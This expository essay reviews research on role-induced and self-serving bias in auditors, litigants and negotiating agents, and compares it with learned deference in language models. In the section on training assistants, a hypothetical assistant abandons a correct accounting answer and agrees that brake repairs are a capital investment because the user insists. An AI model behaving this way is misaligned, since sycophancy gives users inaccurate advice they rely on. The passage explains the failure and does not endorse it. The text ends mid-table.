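# Unintended bias in paid advisors and learned deference in language models

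## Paid advisors, unintended bias and the training of language models

People and firms pay advisors for judgments that they cannot easily make themselves. An auditor checks a company's accounts, an expert witness interprets evidence for a court, a lawyer estimates the odds of winning a case, and a financial advisor recommends where to put savings. The person or firm that hires the advisor, called the retaining party, often prefers a particular answer, and researchers in psychology, law and accounting have studied for decades how that preference affects the advice. Many people now ask similar questions of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. These assistants run on language models, which are programs that developers train on human writing and then on human ratings. Their answers can also shift toward what the user seems to think.

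Arthur Andersen, founder of the accounting firm that bore his name, faced a conflict of interest early in his career. According to *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004), he found that a big client was inflating its profits by recording routine expenses as capital investments. Firms subtract the full amount of an expense from the current year's profit but spread the cost of an investment over many years, so the mislabeling made the current year's profit look higher. The client demanded a clean report, and Andersen replied that he would not give one for all the money in Chicago.

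There were at least three ways he could have given in, and the signed report might have looked the same in each. He could have lied, signing accounts that he knew to be false. Analysts at Morgan Stanley did something like this, according to Moore and Loewenstein, when they went on television to recommend shares that they themselves thought overvalued. He could have knowingly shaded the report, letting doubtful items through and telling himself that the total was still roughly within the rules. Or he could have gone through the books with the client's explanation in mind, found it reasonable, and signed a report that he believed.

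These are not sharply separated. Moore and Loewenstein quote an audit professional who told the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, how accounting fraud tends to start. A company under pressure over its quarterly earnings makes a few tweaks that nobody there thinks are really wrong, then has to build on them in the next quarter and the one after. Auditors can also be compromised gradually. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process moral seduction, because most of the professionals caught up in it do not notice the pressure building.

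Professional rules catch dishonesty more easily than this kind of drift. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a code of ethics that forbids members of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants to "knowingly misrepresent facts" or subordinate their judgment to other people's. An auditor who has sincerely come to share the client's view has not knowingly misrepresented anything, and would honestly deny having subordinated his judgment. The code also requires members to be free of conflicts of interest, which is difficult when the company under audit hires, pays and can fire the auditor.

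### Conflict of interest, self-serving bias and motivated reasoning

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written about medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, such as a patient's health or, for an auditor, an honest picture for investors. The secondary interest is often money, but it can be promotion, recognition or a favor to a friend, and most of these are legitimate until they outweigh the primary interest. A conflict exists whether or not the professional gives way to it, so pointing one out is not an accusation.

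Professionals often object that people should judge their decisions, not their finances. The committee answers that the people who rely on a decision usually cannot judge it, that those who can may be able to do so only after the harm is done, and that many decisions are close calls with reasonable arguments on either side. The last point matters most here, because when several answers are defensible, nobody can show from one answer that the advisor was biased.

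Self-serving bias is an actual shift in judgment toward the conclusion that benefits the person judging or their side, whereas a conflict of interest is only a risk of such a shift. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a bias in general as a pattern of judgment that departs systematically from some normative rule. One over-optimistic forecast is therefore only a mistake unless it belongs to a pattern of forecasts that err in the same direction.

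Motivated reasoning is the usual explanation for how someone could shift like that without noticing. It means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants while believing that one is being fair. In the classic account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, the wish to get the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, the wish to reach a particular answer.

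On her account, people with a directional goal try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, rather than simply believing what suits them. Their wish for a particular conclusion affects which memories come to mind and which rules of inference seem to apply. Everything they recall may be true and each step of their reasoning may look sound, so they feel objective. They don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know, and that with the opposite wish they might have found good support for the opposite answer.

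In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked them to recall events from their own lives that bore on the trait. Those led to value introversion were more likely to recall introverted memories first, and recalled more of them. But in a related study, extraverts who had just heard that introversion was the better trait still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did. People can distort their view of the evidence only as far as they can justify it, so an advisor should be more prone to bias when the evidence is ambiguous than when it is clear.

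People judge evidence from others in a similar way. Moore and Loewenstein cite the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's idea that people ask whether they *can* believe a welcome claim, but whether they *must* believe an unwelcome one. An auditor who welcomes a client's explanation of an odd entry in the books only has to find it possible to believe, which is easy.

Moore and Loewenstein also argue that professional duty tends to lose to self-interest because self-interest mostly works automatically, without effort or awareness, while a professional obligation has to be called to mind and thought through. Much of their support comes from general experiments on impulse and attention. In one, people holding a seven-digit number in memory chose cake over fruit salad more often than people holding a two-digit number. Such experiments are only indirect evidence about auditors, and Moore and Loewenstein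 do not claim that every conflict of interest works this way.

Wanting to be accurate does help, but Kunda argues that people also need a better method than the one that misled them, and that they need the accuracy goal early. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, participants showed less bias if they learned before reading the material that they would have to justify their judgments. Learning this after reading, but before giving the judgment, made no difference. If the same holds for advisors, asking them to be impartial when they sign is too late.

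Kunda begins her paper with an old objection to this account, that people may reach convenient conclusions because their prior beliefs make those conclusions look more plausible, not because they want them to be true. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) still raise this problem in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, pointing out that what people want to be true is very often what they already believe, so both explanations predict the same behavior. They regard biased evaluation of new evidence as the clearest case of motivated reasoning. The evidence for biased memory is weaker (a small average effect that varies a lot between studies), which is a problem for Kunda's account because it relies heavily on memory. Selective information seeking is harder to interpret, since someone may look up the other side's arguments in order to rebut them.

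### Measuring bias without knowing the truth

Suppose a lawyer tells her client that they have a 70 percent chance of winning, and they lose. Nobody can tell from that one loss whether she was biased, because clients with a 70 percent chance of winning still lose three times in ten.

Comparing lawyers on opposite sides of real cases does not settle the question either, because lawyers have some choice about whom they work for. Those who think defendants are usually in the right may well end up defending, so their optimism could have come before the job. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, notes this problem with field data and explains the usual way around it, which is to give everyone the same case file, assign them to sides at random, and ask each for the same prediction. Random assignment means that the groups start with the same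 opinions on average, and the case has only one true probability of success. If the groups' predictions differ systematically, at least one group is wrong, and the assigned sides caused the difference.

A little algebra shows what the gap measures. Let T be the true answer, say the amount a court would award, and let e be an error that everyone makes whichever side they are on. Let a be the amount by which the claimant's role pushes estimates up, and b the amount by which the defendant's role pushes them down. Then:

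- average estimate on the claimant's side = T + e + a
- average estimate on the defendant's side = T + e − b
- gap between them = a + b

T and e cancel, so the method works even when nobody knows the truth. But the gap gives only the sum of a and b, so it cannot show which side moved or which is closer to the truth. Suppose the court would award $70,000, everyone guesses $20,000 too low, and each role shifts estimates by $10,000 toward its own side. The claimant's side then averages $60,000 and the defendant's $40,000, so role-induced bias has moved the claimant's side closer to the truth. Spamann raises this possibility. His design also had some students play the judge, which gives a third average for comparison, provided that playing a judge does not shift estimates too.

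The pattern has to show up across many people, with the claimant's estimate higher far more often than the defendant's. A difference within a single pair is not enough because, as Babcock and colleagues observe, the two estimates will nearly always differ.

Random assignment also weakens the objection about prior beliefs, since people assigned a side by lot cannot have had a stronger prior belief in it, on average, than those assigned the other side. But it does not prove that wanting a particular conclusion causes the bias. Spamann prefers the term role-induced bias, meaning a shift that comes from being on a side whether or not the person gains by it, partly because other researchers had found that the shift persists after the role ends, when any motive should be gone.

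People hired to argue for a price will name a slanted one in public, and they may know that it is slanted. To test whether they believe it, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, also asked participants for a private valuation and paid them for coming close to the valuation of an impartial panel. Someone who has only been lying or shading the figure can drop the slant and collect the money. If the slant persists in private, the person has at least partly come to believe it. The test distinguishes advisors who believe their figures from those who lie or knowingly shade them, but it cannot tell the liars from the shaders.

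### How developers make an assistant

A language model takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's adjustable values, which often number in the billions. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of writing, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts these values to raise the probability of the text that actually came next. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it is not yet a good assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

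In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with good answers that people have written or chosen, and train the model on these examples using the same next-piece procedure. The model learns to imitate these answers and starts to respond like a helpful expert.

Preference training relies on the fact that people find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In a common version, the assistant produces two answers to one request and a person picks the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a separate reward model to score answers. They fit the scores so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), where e is about 2.72. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about an 88 percent chance. Then the assistant writes new answers,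 the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the assistant's earlier version. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, and some replace many of the human choices with another model's.

The score estimates how much a rater would like an answer. It tracks accuracy only as far as raters can recognize accuracy and prefer it. For mathematics and computer code, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check, but most questions people ask an advisor have no such check.

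Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the cost of fixing a delivery van's brakes counts as a capital investment. The assistant correctly answers that it is an ordinary expense. The user replies that he is fairly sure it is an investment, because his brother treats it that way. The assistant apologizes, says he is right, and explains how to spread the cost over five years. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Nothing in the user's reply was relevant to the accounting. If he had added that the van also got a new engine, good for another eight years, it would have been reasonable for the assistant to change its answer somewhat.

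Sycophancy is one form of learned deference, the tendency a model acquires in training to give weight to what the user says or seems to want. Much of this deference is useful, because users usually know their own circumstances better than the model does. Where developers publish the model at each stage of training, researchers can test which stage contributes most to the harmful part. Testing whether answers shift toward the one a user seems to favor is simpler with models than with people, because researchers can put the same question to the same model many times, changing only the favored answer, and compare the averages.

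An auditor and an assistant can both end up repeating the client's own opinion back to him, but the causes and remedies may differ. An auditor reads the file with the possibility of losing the fee and the client in the background. An assistant collects no fee, and any pull it has toward agreement was there before the conversation began. The raters whose choices went into its training somewhat resemble the party that retains an auditor, because they decided which answers would succeed. Even if the two shifts had the same cause, they might not have the same remedy. A regulator can change who pays the auditor and a developer can retrain the model, but neither step carries over neatly to the other case. Anyone can try asking either one for an impartial answer.

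## Litigants and law students who read the same case file

A trial costs both sides money, so both should usually prefer to settle, and about 95 percent of civil disputes do settle. In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) asked why the rest do not. One possible reason is that each side expects too much from the judge. To test this, they gave 160 students, half of them law students, the same case file and randomly assigned each to play the plaintiff or the defendant.

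The file contained 27 pages of testimony and reports from a real accident in Texas. A car had run into the back of a motorcycle at an intersection with poor sight lines, and the injured motorcyclist was suing the driver for $100,000. No witness had seen the collision. The driver admitted drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicted on whether he was still impaired. The motorcyclist may have been careless too, and under Texas law he would get nothing if he was more at fault than the driver. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), who reused the file for *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, explain that the original researchers wanted an ambiguous case because they expected it to produce more self-serving judgments than a simple one.

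Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge who read the same file had awarded, and said what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair. The award, which the students did not know, was $30,560. (According to Stark and Milyavsky, there was no judge; someone with experience of civil litigation had read the file and valued the case. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two sides.) Students who guessed within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus, which was small next to the $10 at stake in the negotiation.

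On average, plaintiffs' guesses of the award were $14,527 higher than defendants', a gap of nearly half the actual award. Their estimates of a fair settlement were $17,709 higher. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favor and thought a judge would find those arguments more convincing.

### From disagreement to failed settlements

The students then tried to settle. Babcock and colleagues describe the rules they used with this case in 1997. The two sides had 30 minutes and made sealed offers every five minutes. If the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. Each round without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if time ran out, the plaintiff got the judge's award.

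Let P be the award that the plaintiff expects, D the award that the defendant expects, and c the further fees that each would pay by waiting for the judge's decision. The plaintiff gains by accepting anything above P − c, and the defendant gains by paying anything below D + c, so a price suits both only if P − D is less than 2c. If each side still has $10,000 of fees ahead, P can exceed D by up to $20,000. Each failed round of bargaining reduces the remaining fees, so a pair with very different expectations has to settle early or not at all. The range of acceptable prices is even narrower for bargainers who also refuse any price that they consider unfair.

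In the 1997 experiment, the two sides' guesses differed by $6,562 on average in the 39 pairs that settled and by $41,800 in the 10 that did not. That doesn't prove the disagreement caused the failures, since stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse to settle.

The original four researchers had addressed this problem in an experiment published in 1995. They told some students their role before they read the file and others afterwards, just before the negotiation. Students who learned their role after reading showed no self-serving bias and settled more easily. The bias therefore seems to arise while people read, which fits Tetlock's results on accountability. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in their review *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. Reading the file first is not much of a remedy for real litigants, though, because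 they know their side from the moment of the accident.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 comparison in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. Participants who knew their role before reading the case file again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. Using a Bayesian analysis, Hippel and Hoeppner found that most of the credibility went to a model in which knowing the role has no effect, rather than to the original finding. They attribute this to the smaller effect and still call the replication successful. That description is generous, although the direction held up and so did the proposed mechanism, since self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of role on settlement. The original numbers are not a reliable guide to how many real lawsuits fail to settle for this reason.

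### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

Babcock and colleagues tested a remedy for bias in people who already know their side. They paired 98 MBA students from the University of Chicago and the University of Pennsylvania and made the negotiation results count toward their grades. After reading the file, the students in 23 of the 49 pairs got a note warning that disputants often neglect the weaknesses in their own case and are then surprised by the judge's ruling. The note asked the students to list the weaknesses in theirs. Nobody showed the lists to the other side.

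| | No note (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average rounds to settle | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal costs per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed without the note and one failed with it, so the drop is large but is based on few cases. The remaining gap of $4,676 is also uncertain. Its standard error is $6,091, so the true gap could be zero or more than $10,000.

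In an earlier experiment by the same group, telling disputants about the bias did not reduce it or make them settle more often. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune, which psychologists call the bias blind spot.

The two approaches overlap more than this suggests. Stark and Milyavsky reproduce a fuller version of the 1997 note, which also told students that plaintiffs' answers in earlier experiments had typically been $20,000 higher than defendants', and that large differences led to legal expenses. A student could have responded by moving his guess a few thousand dollars without rethinking anything. That is less likely because the earlier warning failed, which suggests that a warning alone doesn't prompt people to correct themselves. But this inference relies on comparing two separate experiments.

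Stark and Milyavsky tested the same idea on 468 students at twelve American law schools. They had the students play the lawyers instead of the parties, cut a sentence they found too suggestive from the note, and changed the fairness question to ask what the students themselves considered fair, regardless of the judge's award. They also raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation, which made the award $45,840.

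Without the note, lawyers for the plaintiff predicted an award $8,172 higher than lawyers for the defendant did, a marginally significant difference. The settlements they considered fair were $16,351 higher. Listing weaknesses removed the gap in predictions, but the gap in fair settlements was still $15,684. So the exercise helped students predict what someone else would decide but barely changed what they thought their client deserved.

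The same researchers measured each student's need for closure, or how much a person prefers a definite answer to ambiguity. Students with a stronger need showed more bias. When students predicted the award, only the 14 percent with the highest scores showed a significant bias. When they judged fairness, all but the 11 percent with the lowest scores did. But students with a strong need for closure seemed to benefit from the note as much as the others.

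Nobody has shown that listing a case's weaknesses works on practicing lawyers. Stark and Milyavsky report that Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried this with lawyers predicting the outcomes of their own cases and could not reproduce the benefit. Goodman-Delahunty's group suggested that people who have invested more in a case may resist the exercise more, and the students had spent only half an hour on theirs.

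### Arguing a case for ten minutes

The students in the accident experiments stood to gain from a good settlement and argued mainly about facts. Spamann removed both features. His 391 participants were law students at two leading American schools, and the case was *U.S. v. Newman*, in which two hedge fund managers had traded on inside information that reached them through a chain of other people. The legal question was what kind of benefit the original leaker must have received for the managers to be guilty. An appeals court had sided with the managers, and the government wanted the Supreme Court to reverse.

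Spamann ran the exercise in six semesters between 2016 and 2019. Students worked in groups of three, with one arguing for the government (the petitioner), one for Newman (the respondent), and one playing a justice. In most semesters they got their roles in class, read for 15 to 30 minutes and argued for 10. Then each student predicted the winner in an anonymous survey.

About half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, against about a fifth of those who had argued for Newman. The justices were in between, at 40 percent. The gap was 30 percentage points, plus or minus 11, and it went in the same direction every semester. Students in the first semester had their roles five days ahead instead of a few minutes, and the gap was practically the same, so the bias seems to arise quickly and then stop growing. Spamann points out that a 30-point gap is consistent with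 70 percent of the students having no bias at all.

In the last two semesters, a randomly chosen half of the students saw a reminder at the top of the survey. It told anyone who had argued for a side that they had been playing an advocate's role, and that the instructor now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 among those who got their roles in class but did not see it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only 51 advocates saw the reminder, and Spamann says that the data can't rule out a sizeable benefit. Oddly, students who saw it were more likely to predict a government win whichever side they had argued, perhaps because it pushed them toward even odds when they would otherwise have leaned against the government.

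### Do people have to want their side to win?

Spamann's students had no financial stake in the outcome, and they had finished arguing when they made their predictions. Motivated reasoning therefore does not obviously explain why they were still biased. Some researchers think that people can become biased without wanting to win.

Their alternative is coherence-based reasoning, which the legal scholar Dan Simon has applied to court cases. In this account, people faced with conflicting evidence build the story that fits together best, and the emerging story changes how much weight they give each piece of evidence. In the formal version, facts and possible verdicts form a network. A fact that supports a verdict strengthens it, and a stronger verdict strengthens the facts that support it and weakens the ones that don't, until the network settles. Being asked to argue for one side is enough to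 tip the network toward that side. The person then sees strong evidence for one side and weak evidence for the other, even though the evidence was fairly evenly mixed.

The two explanations lead to different predictions:

- If the current wish to win drives the bias, the bias should mostly disappear when the role ends and only accuracy pays. It should also be stronger in people who care more about winning.
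- If coherence drives it, the bias should outlast the role and resist payment for accuracy, because the person now sees the evidence itself differently. People should also rate the same piece of evidence differently before and after they take a side.

Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, designed three experiments to separate them. In the first, 149 students in Bonn played interns working for the prosecution or the defense of Hans, an employee accused of stealing €5,200 from his company's safe. A technician was 95 percent sure he had seen Hans leaving the accounts office in a hurry. But a manager had seen Hans across town about 45 minutes later, and the journey took at least that long. The students spent 20 minutes sketching a closing argument for their side. They then predicted how real judges would decide, and earned €5 if they were right. Engel and Glöckner had asked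 four judges at a German regional court how they would decide, and three would have convicted.

Among the prosecution's interns, 64 percent predicted a conviction, against 50 percent of the defense's. The second experiment, with 92 students, raised the prize to €100, which the researchers paid in one case out of ten. The figures were then 56 and 40 percent, so the larger reward had no visible effect on the gap. Both results are statistically fragile. Engel and Glöckner used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction and are easier to pass. Even so, the second experiment fell just short of the usual threshold for significance until they dropped seven students whose own verdict differed from the one they predicted.

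To see whether the students had come to view the evidence differently, the researchers had them rate similar clues before and after the case. Beforehand, a student might judge how far a witness's 95 percent certainty showed that a man had brought flowers for a colleague. Afterwards, the same student judged the technician's certainty about Hans. The students lowered their ratings of evidence that hurt their side but hardly raised their ratings of evidence that helped it. The changes in ratings statistically accounted for the effect of role on predictions, while differences in which documents the students chose to reread did not. However, the second ratings came after the prediction, so some students may have adjusted their view of the evidence to fit an answer they had already given.

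The third experiment kept the students in their roles but had them prepare for a plea bargain, which made accuracy useful to their side. It had only 29 participants, so the students' predictions prove little. On average, the prosecution's interns asked for a fine of 70 days' income, and the defense's interns offered 18. But the fine would be the midpoint between the two offers, so part of that difference may be ordinary haggling.

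These findings count against the idea that people stay biased only while they have something to gain. They are weaker evidence against motivated reasoning as Kunda describes it, because a wish to win could have shaped the story while the students were writing it, and the story could have outlasted the wish. Simon and two colleagues found signs of such a wish when they asked people to investigate a university cheating case for either the university or the student. Although they were told to be fair and objective, the investigators came to hope that their side would win, and in follow-up work those who hoped for it more strongly were more biased.

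Stark and Milyavsky's results are also hard to explain by coherence alone. If the whole bias came from reweighing the evidence, listing weaknesses should have reduced the gap in judgments of a fair settlement as well as the gap in predictions, since both depend on the same file. It reduced only the gap in predictions. It seems likely that reweighing the evidence explains most of the bias in predictions, while judgments of fairness also depend on what people want. The original accident researchers similarly suggested that the prospect of earning more made the students favor different norms of fairness.

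Either way, Spamann's reminder came after the students had built their arguments, and a request for neutrality gave them no reason to go back to the facts they had discounted. Listing weaknesses sends people back to those facts, and Simon found that asking people to consider the opposite reduces coherence shifts. Taking more time might also help. In Engel and Glöckner's first two experiments, the students who took longest over their predictions showed no significant bias, but the researchers could not tell whether thinking longer removed the bias or unbiased people found the case harder to decide.

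Engel and Glöckner conclude that advocates with no money or career at stake would still be biased toward their own side. They expect the bias to be stronger in real prosecutors and defense lawyers, who do have money and careers at stake.

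## Auditors hired by the firms they audit

An auditor, unlike a lawyer, should not take the client's side, although the client pays both. Public companies in the United States must pay an outside accounting firm to check their financial reports. Congress introduced this rule in the 1930s to restore confidence in the markets after the crash of 1929. In 1984 Chief Justice Warren Burger described the auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public. Companies already employ their own accountants, so an outside audit adds little unless the auditor is independent.

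Shareholders most need an honest audit, but they do not hire the auditor. A large company may have many thousands of shareholders, and none of them has much reason to spend time and money organizing the others. Charging the company spreads the cost over all of them, but it also means that the company picks the auditor and can choose another firm next time. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, left that arrangement in place.

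### How an auditor drifts

Moral seduction theory, which Moore and colleagues set out in 2006, starts from the pressures auditors face when the companies they audit hire them. The most obvious is the risk of losing the client. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, so auditors have a reason not to write one. Some economists argue that big accounting firms should resist this pressure better because they can afford to lose any one client, but studies of firm size have not settled the matter. The partner in charge of an audit is more exposed than the firm, because a partner's career depends heavily on individual accounts.

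Accounting firms also want to sell their audit clients other services, such as consulting and tax advice. By 1999 these services brought in 66 percent of the major firms' revenues and 70 percent of their profits. A firm may discount the audit to build a relationship that becomes profitable later. If it also helps design a client's accounting systems, it ends up auditing its own work. Auditors at all levels also take jobs with companies they have audited, as some at Arthur Andersen did with Enron, and an auditor hoping for such a job has a reason to be agreeable.

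The evidence that these pressures harm audits is mixed. Moore and colleagues call the evidence on hiring and firing indirect, and researchers disagree about whether high consulting fees bias auditors. Several studies have found that audits get worse the longer an auditor works for a client, which would fit bias that develops gradually.

These pressures are easy to miss because nobody has to ask for anything improper. The client usually proposes the figures, and the auditor decides whether they comply with accounting rules. In experiments by Kristina Diekmann and colleagues, people were more willing to approve a biased proposal from someone else than to make one themselves. An auditor may therefore accept an aggressive figure that they would not have proposed.

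Auditors also have to justify their work to clients and to their own superiors, and they know what both would like to hear. Tetlock found that accountability reduces bias most reliably when people cannot guess what their audience thinks. Otherwise, they tend to shift toward the audience's view, sometimes without realizing it, and then look for reasons to justify the shift.

The theory's third part concerns what happens over several years. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a client keep an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly past that edge. Objecting would cast doubt on the auditor's earlier decision, so he lets it pass. In the third year he approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, he and the client are working together to hide what they did.

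At each step, the auditor can speak up and take a sure loss now, such as the client's business and perhaps a legal penalty, or stay quiet and risk a worse loss later. People who have to choose between losses often prefer to gamble, so an auditor can go from a debatable judgment to deliberate fraud without ever deciding to be corrupt.

This makes the theory hard to test on real audits. In hearings in 2000, members of the Securities and Exchange Commission looked for an email or memo that would prove intentional bias, and the accounting industry replied that there was no evidence consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues compare this to demanding proof that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. Auditors who do not know they are biased would not write such a memo. This argument is fair, but it also means that a lack of evidence from individual cases cannot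 count for or against the theory.

The same paper offers a second theory, issue-cycle theory, to explain why the rules let these pressures persist. Small groups with a lot at stake, such as accounting firms, lobby steadily for rules that suit them and present these rules as good for the public, while investors are too scattered to organize. Occasionally such a group overreaches and causes losses large enough to provoke an outcry. Politicians respond with a visible reform, public attention fades, and the lobbying resumes over details that few people follow. In 2000, for example, the Commission proposed to ban auditors from selling several other services to their audit clients. The accounting firms lobbied hard, 46 members of Congress contacted the Commission's chairman to question the plan, and he settled for requiring companies to disclose what they pay their auditors. After Enron, Sarbanes-Oxley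 banned many of these services but left out tax work and allowed case-by-case exemptions. It also required companies to change their lead audit partner every five years, but not their accounting firm.

### An experiment with working auditors

Moore and colleagues published three experiments on conflicts of interest in 2010. The first involved 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. They had worked as auditors for five years on average. Nine of them later asked the researchers to leave out their answers.

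Each auditor read five short cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. In one, a sporting goods chain sold memberships that lasted one year, three years or a lifetime. It counted all $1.28 million of the fees as income for that year, although most members would be entitled to discounts for years to come. The auditors said whether they accepted the company's accounting and what figure they would have reported themselves.

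Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The other half read that an outside investor considering an investment in the company had hired them to examine its accounts. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037) but modest. Each auditor judged five cases, so it amounts to about two extra approvals for every five auditors.

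As with the lawyers, the gap does not show which group was closer to the truth, because auditors working for an investor may have been too suspicious. In several cases the investor's version also mentioned that KPMG, one of the Big Four, regularly audited the company, so the two roles may not have felt very different.

The auditors' own figures also leaned toward the company when it had hired them, but Moore and colleagues report that this difference was not significant, with a p value of 0.081. The F statistic they print with it, 4.07 with 1 and 125 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a p value of about 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. At least one of the printed numbers must be wrong, so this result is weak evidence for or against bias in the auditors' own figures.

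The experiment also bears on the idea that auditors accept figures more easily when someone else proposes them. Half of the auditors worked out their own figure before seeing the company's accounting, and the other half judged the company's accounting first. If the idea is right, the second group should have approved the accounting more often, but the order made no significant difference.

These auditors were unusually wary. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice (the Supreme Court later overturned it), and several worried that the firm's fate would reflect badly on them. They had also signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". They rejected the accounting nearly three quarters of the time, whereas real audit reports almost always endorse it, though the researchers had deliberately written cases that pushed the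 limits of the rules. The auditors weren't paid for siding with the company and never met a client. Real relationships might produce a larger bias, but the risk of a lawsuit, which was absent from these hypothetical cases, might reduce it.

### Agents for buyers and sellers

The first experiment did not reward the auditors for accuracy, so it could not show whether they believed their answers. In real audits, it is also hard to separate the effect of money from the effect of knowing the client. For each of the other two experiments, the researchers recruited 112 members of the public through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers.

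Participants worked in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. All four read the same background report on E-Settle, a company that resolves disputes online. The buyer and seller each publicly stated what the company was worth. Their agents either endorsed these figures or suggested changes, and named the most the buyer should pay and the least the seller should accept. The buyer and seller then negotiated a price, and their earnings depended on it.

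Each agent also gave a private judgment that only the experimenter would see, and the instructions asked agents to be as impartial as possible. Agents earned an extra $3 if their figure was within $3 million of the value chosen by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors. The panel's value was $14 million.

Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both averages were outside the range that would have earned the bonus, $11 million to $17 million. The agents' private figures tended to follow the public figures of the people they worked for, but whether they worked for a buyer or a seller still had an effect after the researchers controlled for that.

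To see what money did, the researchers used three pay schemes:

- Some agents got a flat $9.
- Some got $3 plus the same commission as the person they represented, which was 50 cents for every million dollars by which the price was above zero (for sellers) or below $30 million (for buyers).
- Some got $3 plus between nothing and $10 of "future business", which the client awarded after the negotiation. This is closest to the position of an auditor who hopes to keep a client.

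Pay had no significant effect on the private valuations or on the gap between the two sides. Agents on a flat fee were still biased, even though they gained nothing by favoring their client. Pay did seem to affect what agents said publicly. Only 17 percent of those hoping for future business endorsed the client's figure without changes, compared with about half of the others. Two thirds of the changes they suggested were toward a more extreme figure, so their lower endorsement rate was not a sign of independence.

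Moore and colleagues had expected larger financial interests to produce more bias, but did not find this. They suggest this is because money is an obvious motive. People who slant a figure for pay can tell themselves they did it for the money, whereas people who slant it for nothing may resolve the inconsistency by coming to believe it. By that reasoning, though, agents on commission should have been less biased in private than agents on a flat fee, and the researchers found no significant difference in that direction either.

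A simpler possibility is that the experiment was too small. It had only 56 agents, split between two roles and three pay schemes, or about nine per group, so a moderate effect of pay could easily have gone undetected. The sums were also only a few dollars. Field data on advisors who live on commissions are a better guide to how pay affects advice.

In the third experiment every agent got $9, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat next to them but only exchanged paperwork, and others first spent a few minutes talking with them about their home towns, hobbies and families. The private valuations were again far apart, at $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents, and closeness had no significant effect. When the researchers pooled the two groups who had met their clients, those agents leaned toward the client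 by $3.5 million on average, compared with $1.4 million for agents who had not, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.11). A few minutes of conversation is also far less contact than an auditor may have with a client over several years.

The buyers and sellers in this experiment could not put their roles aside, even though they too earned money for accurate private estimates. The sellers' estimates averaged $18.4 million, and the buyers' averaged $11 million.

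These results support the claim that people on one side come to believe a slanted figure, but not that money or friendship causes it. The only thing the biased agents shared in every version was having a side. This is close to what Spamann found with law students, as did Engel and Glöckner. Banning consulting fees would therefore do little for an auditor whose bias comes from working for the company at all. Paying auditors from a central pool, so that the company no longer chooses them, would address that bias more directly.

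### What the agents knew about their own bias

In the second experiment, the agents acknowledged that their role had biased their private valuations, rating the effect at 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 10 (powerful bias). But they estimated a much smaller effect when the researchers asked for it in dollars. Sellers' agents said their role had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents said it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million.

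Moore and colleagues compare these answers with each side's distance from the experts, and the agents' estimates are much smaller than those distances. (They report a distance of $2.9 million for sellers' agents in the second experiment, which does not match an average of $17.6 million.) The gap between the two sides is a safer measure because it does not depend on the experts being right.

| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
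|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents' private valuation | $17.6 million | $16.5 million |
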